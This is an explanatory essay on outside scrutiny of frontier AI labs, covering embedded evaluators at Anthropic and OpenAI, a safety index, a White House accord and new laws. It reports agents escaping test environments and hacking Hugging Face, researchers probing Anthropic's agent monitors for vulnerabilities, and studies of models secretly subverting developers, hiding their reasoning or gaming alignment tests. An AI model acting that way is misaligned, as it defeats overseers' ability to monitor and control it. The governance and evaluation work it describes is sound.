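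Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture seems to conflict with this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. Accenture might still evaluate Anthropic honestly, but a report that damages Anthropic could also hurt Accenture's own business.

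METR is more independent, because it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. It raised about $71 million from other sources in six months. But Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) points out that its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, that other staff also came from the leading companies, and that those companies give METR access to their models and large amounts of usage. If a company cut off this access, METR would have much less to study.

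METR's record is some reassurance. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report and published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see what METR's objections were before Anthropic responded.

Another worry is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Suppose each of the six read 20 flagged transcripts of agents' work a day. In a five-day week they would read

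6 × 20 × 5 = 600,

which is 0.6% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag. But it is also twelve times as many as the company's own staff were reviewing in August, so a small team could add a lot. It could use AI to read the rest, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI. The drawback is that such AI agents often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to one of those investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

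Even very small outside teams have found real problems when given access to a company's systems. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had done the same at OpenAI for three weeks and had also found new vulnerabilities.

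### Findings that readers cannot see

METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows how much a company may still hold back. Anthropic began this work with METR before the embedded programme and shared sensitive material, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. It then redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR says the redactions also cover some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

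Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and could hand other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The evidence that best explains the danger may also help people create it. If it is withheld, everyone else has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has no product to sell, but it is much weaker than being able to check the reasoning.

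The report may still have put pressure on Anthropic. After reading it alongside Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration in research. Five days after METR published the report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. McCandlish had said that the company was preparing its own analysis anyway, so METR may not have changed the conclusion. But the report would have made a different conclusion awkward to defend.

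### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement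 with four firms*.

Several safety researchers immediately said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR report, says that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would presumably make employees hesitate to share damaging information.

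Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than this proposal.

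Apollo won some protection for its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes, probably rightly, that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

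The lack of access matters most for problems nobody has thought to ask about. Before the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI team had seen a warning sign that leaders elsewhere did not know about. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk to anyone at the company might have passed it on, but one limited to a fixed question and a list of approved staff probably would not have.

Timing is another difficulty. In principles published in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. But companies replace their models so quickly that a four-month study followed by a delay could easily describe a model that is already out of date.

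### What there is to audit

Cotra, although she works at METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but Cotra objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned in training to game them.

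Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to organise each evaluation around specific claims that a developer makes. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Thorough testing does not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

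A single recorded attempt would disprove the third claim. But a record with no attempts would support it only if the fourth claim were also true, because a model that could hide its reasoning might leave the same record. Apollo's method is therefore much better at disproving claims than confirming them. The fourth claim is the most doubtful of the four, given AISI's evidence that models are getting harder to monitor.

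Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given its evaluators the power to hold back a model. The evaluators can embarrass a company that ignores them, but embarrassment had little effect when companies weakened their pledges to pause.

### Grades from public evidence

An outsider can also judge companies without their permission. The Future of Life Institute does this twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff gathered published documents and companies' answers to a survey, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers and governance experts, all volunteers, then graded nine companies in each area, and the Institute averaged their assessments. Existential safety is the area closest to takeover. These were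 the results:

| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Information sharing | Some of the panel's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B+ | Use numerical thresholds tied to risk; treat prevention as seriously as detection |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B− | Let outsiders enforce its thresholds; tell the authorities when a model crosses one |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B− | Appoint an executive risk officer; commission an independent audit |
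| Meta | D+ | F | D+ | Strengthen whistleblower protection; audit its safety framework |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D | Publish a full safety framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D | Publish a full safety framework |
| xAI | F | F | D | Build a substantial safety team; make its thresholds affect deployment |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | Publish a full safety framework |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | Publish a full safety framework; take existential risk seriously |

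The Index's written summary says no company exceeds C− for existential safety, but the scorecard has no grade above D+. Reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". They were sceptical of relying on interpretability and on reading models' chains of thought, because "detection is not prevention". One of the seven reviewers, the computer scientist David Krueger, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

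A method like this tends to reward disclosure. Reviewers can give credit only for what they know about, so a careful but secretive company will look careless, and a company with excellent documents may look safer than it is. A rough way to gauge the effect is to compare the companies' average grades with and without information sharing. On the usual four-point scale, with the six areas weighted equally, Anthropic averages 2.55, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 1.95 and Meta 1.05. Without information sharing, the averages fall to about 2.4, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and the order of these four stays the same. This only partly answers the criticism, because the other grades, including those for safety frameworks, also depend on what companies publish.

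Reviewers also can't see what is happening inside a company. The panel praised OpenAI for strong external testing and a comparatively broad assessment of risks. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and five weeks later OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

The Index is meant to influence companies through their reputations. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, the kind of improvement the Institute hopes for, but approaching American and European legal deadlines may better explain why Meta published it. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Bad grades are probably most useful to people who already have some influence over a company, such as recruits, customers and legislators.

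### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

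On paper this covers the right stage, because a company has to start monitoring a model during training, well before release. The board committee could also matter a great deal, because it is the only body in any of these arrangements that might stop a model before staff begin using it. The Index's reviewers had complained that nobody could tell who at Google DeepMind had that power. But the committee is part of the company it oversees, and its directors have to act in the company's interests.

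Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no deadline or penalty, and none of its four layers includes a public report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. One company could therefore comply by giving METR access for a year, and another by hiring a consultant for a week. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

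Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for November's embedded assessments. But thezvi noticed that OpenAI mentioned the Accord in its announcement and left out Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. A vague agreement can do harm by giving a company an easier commitment to say it has kept.

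### What the law can stop

Laws add penalties, but they mostly deal with what a company publishes or reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It partly covers what happens inside the company, because the framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use and the developer must send the state summaries of its own assessments of that risk. But the developer writes the framework, and one with few firm commitments is hard to violate. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin charges that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

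New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks too, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Faster reporting would help other companies protect themselves, but developers can only report incidents they know about, and OpenAI took eight days to discover the break-in at Hugging Face.

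Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which will be too late if Amodei and Pachocki are right about how fast AI is advancing.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Companies can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that these evaluators must get adequate access, which can include a model's internal computations, its chains of thought and versions with the fewest safety restrictions. A company can skip this assessment if the model is similar to one already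 proven safe, or if the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing access to Europe would hurt any leading company, but a model that staff use only on the company's own computers may never enter that market. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law does not apply to testing, the stage at which the worst incidents have begun.

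Governments can also sue companies after an incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Lawsuits can punish carelessness and deter it in future, but this only helps if people survive the incidents.

None of the four laws clearly lets an outsider stop a model before a company starts using it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that companies needed to disclose their policies for managing the risks of internal use, and that much stronger whistleblower protection should back up those policies. Amodei's November principles for legislation would let regulators block internal use. Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear. Calvin says that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress,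 which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company from developing or deploying AI.
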